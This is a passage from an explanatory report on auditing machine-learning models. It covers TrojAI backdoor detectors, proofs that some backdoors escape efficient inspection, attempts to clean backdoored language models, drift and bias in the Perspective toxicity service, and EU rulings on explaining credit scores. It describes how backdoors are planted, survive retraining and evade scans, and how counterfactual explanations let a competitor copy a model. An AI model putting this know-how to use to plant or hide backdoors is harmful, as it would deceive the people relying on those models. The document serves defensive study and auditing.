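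The tests also make the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice, because half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor, which is surely far more than on a public download site. If 10 out of 10,000 downloadable models had a backdoor, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean models would flag 9 models with backdoors and 999 without. A flag from weight analysis would then be almost useless on its own. A reconstructed trigger is more useful, because the buyer can put it on new images and see whether the labels change.

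### Why detectors carried over poorly

NIST's *Results* warns that a score shows only how well a detector did on one dataset. To measure how much this matters, the test team ran detectors from three successive traffic-sign rounds on each other's models. Most did much worse outside their own round. The best detectors from August 2020 had some success on the December models and little on those from the following February. Purdue's later entries did better on other rounds' models. Some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones.

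Detectors still worked fairly well when the network design or the source of the images changed. They were very sensitive to other changes, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the length of training and the type of trigger. A weight-based detector learns what backdoors look like in models made in a particular way. If a different team trains a model with different settings, both clean and tampered weights may look different.

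This helps to explain the two object-finding rounds in the table. The first had one dataset and two network designs, so a detector could learn the typical weights. The second had several datasets and more designs, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75. The score for trigger reconstruction fell by only 0.03, because it tests what the model does. But trigger reconstruction doesn't transfer easily between tasks, because the search has to change when the input changes from pixels to words or network traffic.

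Weight analysis is also harder on large networks. A large network that does a simple task has many weights it doesn't need, and a backdoor can be spread so thinly across them that no weight statistic looks unusual.

One detector carried over very well to a new version of its task. A team from the research institute SRI examined programs that choose their next move on a grid where some squares contain deadly lava, and measured how each part of the scene pushed the program towards or away from each move. Lava counted against moving forward in a clean program, but not in one with a backdoor. The detector reached an AUC of 0.99 on the first version of the task and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on a later version with randomised layouts. It relied on a behaviour that the backdoor needed to work, which is more likely to survive a change of setting than a pattern in the weights.

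### A limit on every inspection

All these results concern backdoors that the testers knew how to make, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they explored advanced attacks only to a limited extent. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect, even with access to all the weights.

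"Efficient" here means any method whose running time stays manageable as models grow. An inspector with unlimited time could find these backdoors, but no detector will find them quickly unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. A scan that finds nothing therefore can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor.

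The theorem also limits the robustness certificates that Katz and colleagues produced for aircraft networks. Suppose a training method yields perfectly robust classifiers, meaning that no small change to an input ever alters the label. If this kind of backdoor exists for that method, a dishonest provider can deliver a classifier that looks the same but in which every input has a small change that flips the label. A correct verifier would never certify the dishonest classifier, and it couldn't quickly certify the honest one either, because that would tell the two apart. It would have to run for an impractically long time or return "unknown" for both.

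The theorem does not show that backdoors in ordinarily trained models are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the version with visible weights for two particular training methods, and the networks in one of them have only a single hidden layer. Whether it extends to the deep networks that most companies use is an open question. (If the inspector has only black-box access, they have a separate result that covers any classifier.)

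They also suspect that attackers who only poison the training data leave detectable traces. This fits TrojAI's results, since its testers mostly used data poisoning and the detectors found most of the backdoors. So a scan is worth running against a careless attacker, or one who can only slip images into a public dataset. It is much less useful against a provider who controls the whole training process and knows cryptography.

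### Cleaning a model without finding the trigger

Owners can try to remove a backdoor even if inspectors can't be sure of finding it. One method from TrojAI, selective amnesia, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its proper task. The owner then restores that ability by retraining the model on a small set of correctly labelled images. Another method replaces the last layer with a fixed symmetrical pattern and retrains the rest of the network.

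The programme measured such methods by fidelity:

fidelity = share of the trigger's success removed × share of accuracy kept

If cleaning reduces a trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For image classifiers, the best method described in the final report scored above 0.9. It corrects the network's internal activations as the network runs, without changing the weights.

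Language models proved much harder. For NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, teams had 2 models to practise on and 21 for the test. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Even that score overstates its success, because clean models automatically get full marks for the first factor. The published averages imply that about 9 of the 21 models were clean, so doing nothing would have scored about 0.43. Another entry cut the triggers' success to 41%, but its models then answered only 25% of the questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice test, which is no better than guessing.

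None of these methods is guaranteed to work. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive further training. They also analysed a defence that adds random noise to each input before classifying it, much like randomized smoothing. The defence can neutralise a backdoor if the owner knows how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who expects the noise can use a trigger that makes a larger change, and adding more noise may make the classifier too inaccurate to use.

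A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), does offer guarantees, for problems in which the correct answers closely follow certain simple mathematical patterns. The idea is easiest to see with the bank's fraud score, 0.5 × amount in hundreds + earlier payments. Suppose another company supplied the classifier, and the bank fears that a particular $600 payment after two others carries a trigger. The bank doesn't submit this payment. It makes up a random one, say $400 after five others, and submits two inputs:

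- The made-up payment, which scores 2 + 5 = 7.
- The sum of the two payments, $1,000 after seven others, which scores 5 + 7 = 12.

The difference, 12 − 7 = 5, is the correct score for the original payment. Both inputs are random, so they are very unlikely to contain the trigger. To guard against an unlucky choice, the bank can repeat this with many made-up payments and take the median result. The bank needs only black-box access, and it gets the right score without learning whether there was a backdoor.

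The guarantee depends on the pattern in the correct answers, not on the model, so an attacker can't weaken it by hiding the backdoor better. But the bank has to know that such a pattern exists, and nobody has found one for telling stop signs from speed limit signs in photographs.

### Controlling and recording the training

A buyer can also try to prevent backdoors during training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the provider supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training procedure. The proof must also cover the random numbers used, because training normally starts from random weights and a dishonest provider could choose them for its own purposes. The buyer could supply the random numbers, the provider could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

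Producing such a proof takes the provider considerably more work than the training itself. The buyer must also know which training procedure to ask for, which is realistic for a bank that only rents computing power, but less so for one that hires a company for its expertise.

A proof of correct training doesn't help if the data was already poisoned. In the stop sign example, an honest provider could follow the procedure and still deliver a classifier with a backdoor. Buyers can insist on data from sources they trust, and someone may be able to look through all the data for a small classifier, but nobody can do this for models trained on text or images from across the web. Reese and colleagues point out that even a company that trains its own models therefore runs some risk. They cite experiments in which poisoning 1% of the training data, and in some cases far less, was enough.

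The final report recommends checks on a model's provenance (its origin and how it was made) but gives little detail on how to do them. A useful record would list the datasets, the code, the random numbers and every later round of training. If the provider made a cryptographic commitment to each of these, it couldn't change the record afterwards without detection. An auditor could then repeat the training and compare the results, though differences in rounding between chips may prevent an exact match. If someone discovered years later that a public dataset contained stop signs with yellow squares, the records would show which classifiers had been trained on it.

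## Checking the Perspective toxicity classifier through its public interface

People who want to check Perspective can see only the scores it returns, whereas the inspectors in the TrojAI programme had every weight of the models they examined. Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A program sends it a comment and gets back a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely readers are to find the comment toxic. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that would probably drive someone out of the discussion.

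Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021 (Jigsaw, 2021). Its users have included Reddit, the New York Times and El País. Each site chooses its own score threshold. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*, an add-on for comment sections, by default rejects any comment that scores above 0.8. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advises against automatic moderation of this kind because the models make too many errors.

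The service will close on 31 December 2026. Demand for a standalone tool has fallen, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and the company will not help users move to a replacement. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, recommend switching to general-purpose language models.

### What queries alone revealed

Anyone could test Perspective by typing in a sentence. Fortune (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" got a toxicity score of 87% in Perspective's first year.

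One sentence can expose a fault but not how common it is. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, sent Perspective millions of tweets and found that it scores German as more toxic than other languages. These are the median scores:

| Texts | German | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random tweets from German-speaking countries and from other European countries | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| Tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, in German and in Italian | 0.132 | 0.026 |
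| The German vaccine tweets and their English translations | 0.132 | 0.012 |

The third row compares the same content in both languages, so the higher German scores in the first two rows are unlikely to mean that people are ruder in German. Translation software might tone down insults, however, so Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, with similar results. Even German summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher than English ones.

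The gap was widest for tweets with high scores, the ones moderators act on. At a threshold of 0.7, which Jigsaw recommends, a moderator would remove about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all the thresholds the team tried, the median increase was about 430%.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collects other disparities that researchers found by querying Perspective. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Perspective flags African-American English too often, and it misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. It also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult after that point has no effect on the score. The published documentation doesn't mention this limit.

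### Measuring a disparity without finding its cause

Nogara and colleagues looked for the cause of the German scores and found that a few values, each recurring identically to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all German results. Other languages did not show this pattern, so the team suspected an error inside the model.

The team first suspected letters such as ä and ü, but German tweets without them had the same pile-ups, and Swedish tweets, which also use such letters, did not. The team then trained two classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the strange values, but neither did better than guessing. The team could not investigate further because it had no access to the model.

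Queries can show which part of an input affects the score, as the marker swap did for the COVID-19 classifiers, but not why the classifier came to respond that way, because different causes can produce the same scores. The people who labelled German comments may have been stricter, or the training data may have contained too few harmless German comments. Jigsaw also adjusts the model's raw scores before returning them, and a coarse adjustment could cause scores to pile up at certain values. Each of these faults would need a different fix.

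Google found the cause of the high scores for sentences like "I am a gay black woman" because it had the training data. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that staff audited the data a second time and found that most comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled "toxic". The classifier had learned to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues call the disparities that outsiders find "measurable but not explicable".

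A website's operators can set a higher threshold for German comments without knowing what causes the gap, although this is a crude fix if the gap varies from comment to comment.

### The rescoring experiment

Jigsaw retrains Perspective without numbering the versions, and it has told users that it can't announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) measured how this retraining affected published results.

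Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers give to language models to see whether the models continue them with toxic text. The published Perspective scores dated from before September 2020. In February 2023 the team submitted the same openings to Perspective again. The number that scored above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 openings had lost the toxic label and 232 had gained it.

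Some of this drop would probably have happened with any new version. The collection was selected to have equal numbers of sentences from the low, middle and high ranges of the old scores, although most ordinary text scores low. This selection favored sentences that the old version had overrated, and a version with different errors would tend to score them lower.

The team also rescored the existing output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks models on toxicity and other measures. HELM's organisers had scored each model's output when they added the model, so they were comparing scores from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the share of output counted as toxic for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic.

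The ranking was already sensitive to small changes in toxic share. The OpenAI model's toxic share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but the models in 17th and 34th place were less than two percentage points apart.

The changes were larger in research on making language models less toxic. For one method, UDDIA, the average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication. Scores for other methods changed by different amounts, so no simple formula can convert old scores into new ones. Researchers who compared new scores for their own method with old scores copied for other methods would have made their method look better than it was.

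### Dependence on a single classifier

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

- 83 use it as a baseline for comparison with other classifiers.
- 61 use it to evaluate language models.
- 50 use it to study online discussion.
- 29 use it to remove toxic text from training data.
- 18 criticise it.

One author sorted the papers by hand. A language model given the same excerpts matched the author's label for type of use in only 80% of cases, so the categories are somewhat rough.

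The review's most worrying finding is that researchers used Perspective at several stages of the same process. If a company removes everything Perspective flags from its training data, it will lose a disproportionate amount of African-American English, and its language model will be worse at understanding and writing that dialect. If the company then tests the model with Perspective, the model will score well because the test has the same bias as the filter.

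Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still study the classifier once it closes in January and can no longer score new texts. They recorded the time of each query because there was no version number to record. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can now compare that dataset's scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

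Perspective may not be worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw published training data, technical papers and its own tests for bias, which made Perspective's faults unusually easy to document.

### How to detect a silent change

An outsider can keep a fixed list of texts, submit them at regular intervals and store the scores with their dates. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend such a control set for benchmarks like HELM.

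If the classifier is deterministic, meaning that the same version always gives the same text the same score, a different score on the same text proves that something has changed. The provider may have changed the weights, changed how it prepares the text, or moved to chips that round differently. Rounding probably explains a change in the eighth decimal place, but not a jump from 0.31 to 0.74. If the classifier isn't deterministic, the tester first has to submit each text several times on the same day to see how much the scores normally vary.

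If 1,000 randomly chosen texts instead all keep their scores, the tester can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the scores of fewer than about 0.3% of similar texts have changed. This assumes the provider is honest, since a dishonest one could store its old answers and replay them.

The next thing to find out is whether the new version is stricter or more lenient. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 texts lose their "toxic" flag and 10 gain one. The other 950 tell us nothing about the direction. If the update were equally likely to remove a flag as to add one, the 50 changes would be like 50 tosses of a fair coin. We would expect 25 removals, with a standard deviation of √50/2, or about 3.5. The actual 40 is 15 more than expected, which is about 4.2 standard deviations. There is a shorter way to calculate this:

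z = (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven only about once in 40,000 tries, so the new version is almost certainly more lenient on texts like these. This is McNemar's test. The conclusion would extend to ordinary comments only if the texts were a random sample of them, not selected by their old scores.

The test doesn't show whether the new version is more accurate. To find out, people have to judge the texts, but only the 50 whose results changed, because both versions are either right or wrong on each of the other 950.

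Other commercial classifiers also change. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested services that recognise speech, facial expressions or the mood of a text, using the same data in spring 2020 and spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 cases, sometimes for the worse. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on spoken digits, partly because it mistook "four" for "five" more often.

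Chen and colleagues recommend tracking each type of mistake separately, since a change in overall accuracy can hide opposite changes. For example, a review classifier can gain two points of accuracy overall by making fewer mistakes on negative reviews, even as it gets worse on positive ones. Because queries cost money, the researchers also developed a method that sends more of them where the classifier's answers vary most. It needed up to 90% fewer queries than random sampling for the same precision.

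### Equal accuracy, different results

Retraining can change people's results even if it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for when models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions.

Their simplest example has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and four classifiers. Each classifier gets a different group wrong and the other three right, so all four are 75% accurate. But any two of them disagree about 50 cases, and every case gets the wrong label from one of the four.

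The more accurate two classifiers are, the less they can disagree. With only two labels, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so if each has an error rate of 5%, they can disagree on at most 10% of cases.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues measured the effect for toxicity classifiers in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024). They trained 40 copies of one classifier on the same data and changed only the random seed, a number that determines some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They discarded the five weakest copies and compared the rest on four datasets. They repeated this with a second classifier and kept 16 copies.

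| | First classifier, 35 copies | Second classifier, 16 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two copies disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Texts on which two copies disagree, averaged over all pairs | 8.3% | 6.9% |

The figures in the first row can only go up as researchers add copies, so the second row is a better guide to the effect of a single retraining. For the first classifier, a new random seed would reverse the label of about one text in twelve and barely change accuracy. The share is probably lower for ordinary comments, because several of the datasets were designed to be difficult.

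Gomez and colleagues compare the first classifier to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. This exaggerates the problem, because a fair coin would split the copies about evenly, while on the disputed texts an average of 86% of them gave the same label. But the copies disagreed about some texts on which all the human raters had agreed. Copies of the second classifier disagreed about racist texts more than twice as often as about texts attacking women or men.

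Two models can also agree on every label and still give very different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model estimates a case's risk at 9.3% and another at 40.0%. Such differences matter for a service like Perspective because each site sets its own threshold.

After a reversal, a site may accept the same words in June that it blocked in May. If the site handles appeals by running the latest version, the commenter may win or lose for reasons unrelated to the comment. The consequences are more serious in other uses, such as predicting whether defendants will be arrested again, which Marx and colleagues studied. Switching from the most accurate simple model to one about a percentage point less accurate changed 17% of the predictions. For 44% of people, at least one model within that margin gave a different prediction from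 the most accurate one.

### What each remedy would cost

Jigsaw had good reason to keep retraining Perspective, because people invent new slurs and code words that a classifier from 2017 would miss. Some updates also seem to have corrected faults. In the rescoring experiment, many of the openings that lost the toxic label contained words such as "black" or "white", while the largest score increases were for text with slurs.

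Leaving the updates unannounced is harder to justify. It saves the provider some work and avoids telling abusive users when to look for new gaps, but those users can detect an update with a control set, just as an auditor can.

A version number returned with every score would take little effort to provide and would reveal nothing about the weights. With one, HELM's organisers would have known when to rescore their models. Users would need to recheck their thresholds after each update, and they would have to trust the number unless the provider used cryptographic methods to fix each version. Some newer services still don't offer one. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI's free moderation service has a single "latest" label, and the model behind it can change.

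With frozen releases, the provider keeps old versions running alongside the new one. Researchers can repeat a study, websites can test an update before adopting it, and people reviewing an appeal can use the version that made the original decision. But the provider has to pay for servers and maintenance, and old faults stay in use. For example, websites that kept a frozen version of Perspective would also have kept its bias against German. Abusive users could also practise evading a version that doesn't change. Providers could limit these problems by retiring each version on a date announced in advance.

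If the provider publishes the weights, anyone can keep using the model after the provider loses interest, and auditors can study its internals. But abusive users can test any number of rewordings in private, and the weights may reveal comments from the training data. Users also have to run the model on their own computers and fix its faults themselves. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18. It was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of what is toxic.

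Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release Perspective's models and the instructions it gave to the people who labelled the comments. The case for release becomes stronger once the service closes, because nobody could then use the models to evade it. Researchers might learn from the weights how the German pile-ups arise, and the instructions might explain some of the other disparities. Keeping a successor up to date is harder, because it will need maintenance long after a research grant usually ends.

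## Explaining credit scores in Austria and publishing one in Germany

Anyone could test Perspective on as many texts as they liked, but a person with a bad credit score usually sees only one number, and sometimes not even that. The European Union gives people a legal right to an explanation when such a score determines something important, and a dispute over a phone contract in Vienna has clarified what the explanation must contain.

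### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, relying on a credit score that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had calculated automatically. The Court of Justice of the European Union calls the customer CK in its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

CK wanted to know how the company had arrived at the score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data and that the rest was a trade secret. But the score and other information it sent showed that CK had very good credit, so the reply did not explain the bad score that had led the phone company to refuse the contract.

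An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by neither explaining the score properly nor justifying its failure to do so. The company supplied no further information. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city thought the company had already done enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), which considered it highly likely that the company's information was false.

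### What the court's expert wanted to see

To enforce the ruling, the Vienna court had to specify exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must hand over. It asked a university professor, who listed what CK would need to reproduce the score:

- the personal data that went into it, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the number that the company had assigned to each piece of data
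- the ranges within which different data receive the same number.

For example, if a company gives 5 points to people aged 30 to 39 and 8 points to people aged 40 to 49, a 38-year-old would learn that they got 5 points and would get 8 at 40. The formula also had to produce CK's actual score from CK's numbers.

A dishonest company could still pass this test, because it is easy to invent a formula that gives one particular score. The expert therefore also asked for a list of at least 100 scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated for other people with the same rule, from six months before CK's score to six months after. The company would document either all of these scores in the same way as CK's, or at least 25 that the court chose. Dun & Bradstreet would have to justify every score that didn't match the formula. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to its computer systems.

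This tests whether the company applies the rule it described. If the court chose 25 scores at random and all of them matched, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 11% of the scores came from a different rule. With 100 matching scores, the limit would be about 3%. The company could still have a secret exception for a small group, but it could hardly have made up a formula just for CK.

Dun & Bradstreet would also have to state who had ordered each score and when it had sent the result. The phone companies and banks that bought the scores should have their own records, so a court could check Dun & Bradstreet's account against them. An auditor who can only query a classifier has no independent record to check its answers against.

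But the list would contain the credit scores of 100 strangers, so the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much CK was entitled to see.

### The ruling of February 2025

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, which lawyers had debated for years. A company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that people can understand which of their data it used. It must do this even if its method is complicated.

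The Court also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation. People need the explanation to give their side and contest the decision. For example, if Rotterdam had sent a welfare recipient all 500 decision trees in its fraud model, that person would have had the complete rule but probably wouldn't have known what to object to.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the contract if you had lived at your address for two more years". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, says people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

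Counterfactual explanations are short and often useful, but a company can usually choose among many of them. Suppose a score depends on income and sex, and a woman would have been accepted either with a higher income or as a man. If the company mentions only her income, its explanation is true but hides the discrimination.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. The Court of Justice did not grant such a right, and it did not adopt the expert's list. It said that CK can check the personal data itself under another part of the GDPR, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the real result and the one it had sent. The explanation therefore has to be true, but CK may have to rely on someone else to verify it.

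If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the EU Court of Justice ruled that this was incompatible with the GDPR.

Under this arrangement, a court could carry out the expert's test by comparing the formula with 100 other scores, without showing the formula or the scores to CK or a competitor. The court would need someone with the technical knowledge to do this, as the Vienna court recognised when it appointed the professor.

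### How courts and regulators applied the ruling

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association that represents credit agencies. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, because the explanation has to concern the person's own case. Agencies could face fines if they refused to explain their scores or to show the authority the information they claimed was secret.

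Credit agencies could also argue that the right applies only to automated decisions with serious effects, and that they just calculate a score while their customers make the decision. The Court of Justice had largely rejected this argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a later case in which an agency denied making automated decisions. The Austrian court applied the same reasoning and ordered the agency to explain its procedure.

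The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) considered a case that the privacy group noyb brought against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. According to noyb, the authority ordered KSV1870 to explain the score and banned it from running automated credit checks on the complainant. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions of this kind only under certain conditions, such as explicit consent, so explaining an unlawful decision doesn't make it lawful.

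The closest thing to a description of a good explanation comes from a German case. In 2018 a man applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA gave him a score of 85.96%, which the bank classified as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank rejected him, although SCHUFA had no record of any missed payments. If the score was his estimated chance of repaying, about one in seven similar borrowers would default, which would explain why a bank might see a high risk in a score that looks good to a customer.

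According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a court in Wiesbaden ruled in November 2025 that SCHUFA had not explained this score properly. SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on the man's score, explain why they help to predict repayment, and describe how changes in his data would have altered the result, but it may keep its formula secret. The judges were also not persuaded by SCHUFA's claims of confidentiality, because the company had already announced a new, fully transparent score.

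Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited the right. In April 2019 a mail-order company looked up a man's score. The company could use such scores to automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments, and a lower court thought this possibility was enough to entitle him to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that decision in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually made a decision about the man based on his score.

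This puts people in an awkward position, because the shop and the credit agency have most of the evidence. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a German court, the LG Bayreuth, had made things somewhat easier by presuming that a company which pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone shows otherwise. But that presumption concerns how much the score influenced a decision, so it may not help someone who can't show that there was a decision.

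On the same day, the Austrian court ruled that general economic statistics don't become a person's own data just because an agency uses them to calculate that person's score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the judges did not decide whether an agency must disclose such statistics when it explains a score.

### How explanations give away the model

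Credit agencies are right that explanations can reveal a model. Take an invented lender with two inputs:

score = 300 + 10 × monthly income in hundreds of euros − 60 × late payments in the past year

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 500. A competitor knows that the score is a weighted sum of these two inputs but doesn't know the three numbers 300, 10 and −60. It manages to get the scores of three applicants:

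| Applicant | Monthly income | Late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | €2,000 | 1 | 440 |
| Ben | €2,500 | 1 | 490 |
| Clara | €2,000 | 3 | 320 |

Ben earns 500 euros more than Anna and scores 50 points more, so each 100 euros of income adds 10 points. Clara has two more late payments than Anna and scores 120 points less, so each late payment subtracts 60. Anna's 440 points are therefore the unknown constant plus 200 minus 60, which makes the constant 300.

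A linear score with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 scores are enough to recover it if the applicants differ in suitable ways. If Clara had earned 3,000 euros and made one late payment, the three scores would have given no information about how much late payments lower a score.

Counterfactual explanations can reveal the decision boundary even if the lender keeps all the scores secret. Suppose the lender writes to Anna that it would have accepted her with an income of 2,600 euros, or with no late payments. Both cases score exactly 500, and two points determine the boundary, as with the bank's fraud classifier. An applicant with no late payments needs 2,000 euros a month, and every late payment raises this by 600 euros. The competitor can use this one letter to predict every decision the lender makes.

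With d inputs, d such statements are enough if each gives a point exactly on the boundary. A real lender might round the figures, and some inputs, such as the number of late payments, can only be whole numbers. The competitor would then need more letters.

Counterfactuals are also much more informative than plain labels. Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose income is above a threshold somewhere between 0 and 10,000 euros. Someone who sees only "accepted" or "rejected" needs up to 14 queries to find the threshold to within one euro by halving the range each time, while someone who gets a counterfactual needs only one.

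The Wiesbaden judgment has this problem because it lets SCHUFA keep its exact weights secret but requires it to describe how changes in a person's data would alter the score. In a linear score, the weight is the number of points the score changes for each unit of an input. SCHUFA can protect the weights only by giving vague answers, which are also less useful to the customer.

More complicated models don't have a straight boundary, but people can copy them by training a new model on the original's answers. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020), in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, show that in theory this requires only the original's labels, not its training data. The copier can invent as many inputs as they like and have the classifier label them, so a sufficiently flexible copy can get as close to the original as the copier wants. In practice the number of queries is limited, and the copier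 may not know which inputs matter most.

Copying a model can also be useful to its owner. Unceta and colleagues, one of whom worked for the Spanish bank BBVA, suggest replacing a model with a copy that is easier to interpret. They apply their method to mortgage risk.

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models on the machine learning platforms of Amazon and BigML almost perfectly. They needed 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes for a model that predicts income from census data, and 1,150 queries for a decision tree trained on German credit data. In 2020 Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs found that counterfactual explanations made it possible to copy black-box models closely with few queries, probably because each counterfactual is a point near the decision boundary, where random queries seldom land.

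A credit agency is harder to copy than these services. It calculates scores from its own records, so a competitor can't type in 1,000 imaginary people and would have to collect explanations from many real ones. Campaigners tried something similar in 2018, when the OpenSCHUFA project asked Germans to donate their SCHUFA reports so that researchers could study the secret score. More than 2,000 people did. The risk to trade secrets is therefore real, but it grows with the number of explanations one party can collect, and giving CK a single explanation adds very little to it.

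### SCHUFA's published score

SCHUFA avoided the problem in March 2026 by introducing a score with a public formula. The agency has data on about 68 million people, nearly all adults in Germany. Its older scores were percentages based on more than 250 possible factors, according to PPC Land. The new score runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria. SCHUFA says each criterion gives a number of points, which people can add up themselves. An online tool shows people the formula and the data SCHUFA holds on them, and SCHUFA says they need no knowledge of statistics to use it.

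According to Expatica's guide for foreigners, the criteria include missed payments, the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, the time at their current address, recent loans, and recent enquiries about accounts and credit cards. Someone without payment defaults gets up to 264 points, according to both this guide and Profee's *SCHUFA 2026 update*, which also gives a maximum of 69 points for the oldest bank contract.

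Someone with the maximum on both criteria would have 264 + 69 = 333 points, a third of the highest possible score. If they then closed an old account and kept only a new one, they could lose at most 69 points, whereas they could lose up to 264 for a payment default. Someone thinking about changing banks can therefore find out in advance how many points they might lose, which CK could not have done.

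The published formula also does much of what the Vienna expert wanted. Everyone can check their own score, so if SCHUFA secretly used a different rule for some people, any of them who checked would notice. Companies see the same score as the customer, which should prevent conflicting results like those in CK's case. The formula is also no longer a secret that a competitor could steal.

But the formula doesn't show what a company does with the score. SCHUFA says that banks also use other data, and each company can set its own threshold. A customer can calculate that they have 695 points and still not know whether this is enough for a loan.

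SCHUFA says the new score applies to banks, phone companies, retailers and mail-order firms. This list shows which industries the score is meant for, but not how many companies have stopped using older or custom-made scores. TeamBank, for example, had a special SCHUFA score for its own loans, and the mail-order company in the Austrian case could choose between an agency's score and one from its own corporate group.

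### Complaints about the new score

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), examines complaints that the federation's advice centres received between March and May 2026. It reports that some people's ratings fell when SCHUFA switched to the new score, although nothing in their finances had changed. Several people who asked why received only general replies. The advice centres selected particularly striking cases, so the report can't be used to estimate how common these problems are.

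One man wrote that he had more than 300,000 euros available at any time and no debts, but scored only 695. If he also had no payment defaults on record, he would have received the full 264 points for that criterion and 431 of a possible 735 points, or about 59%, for the other eleven. His savings apparently didn't help, and none of the criteria that Expatica lists measures wealth.

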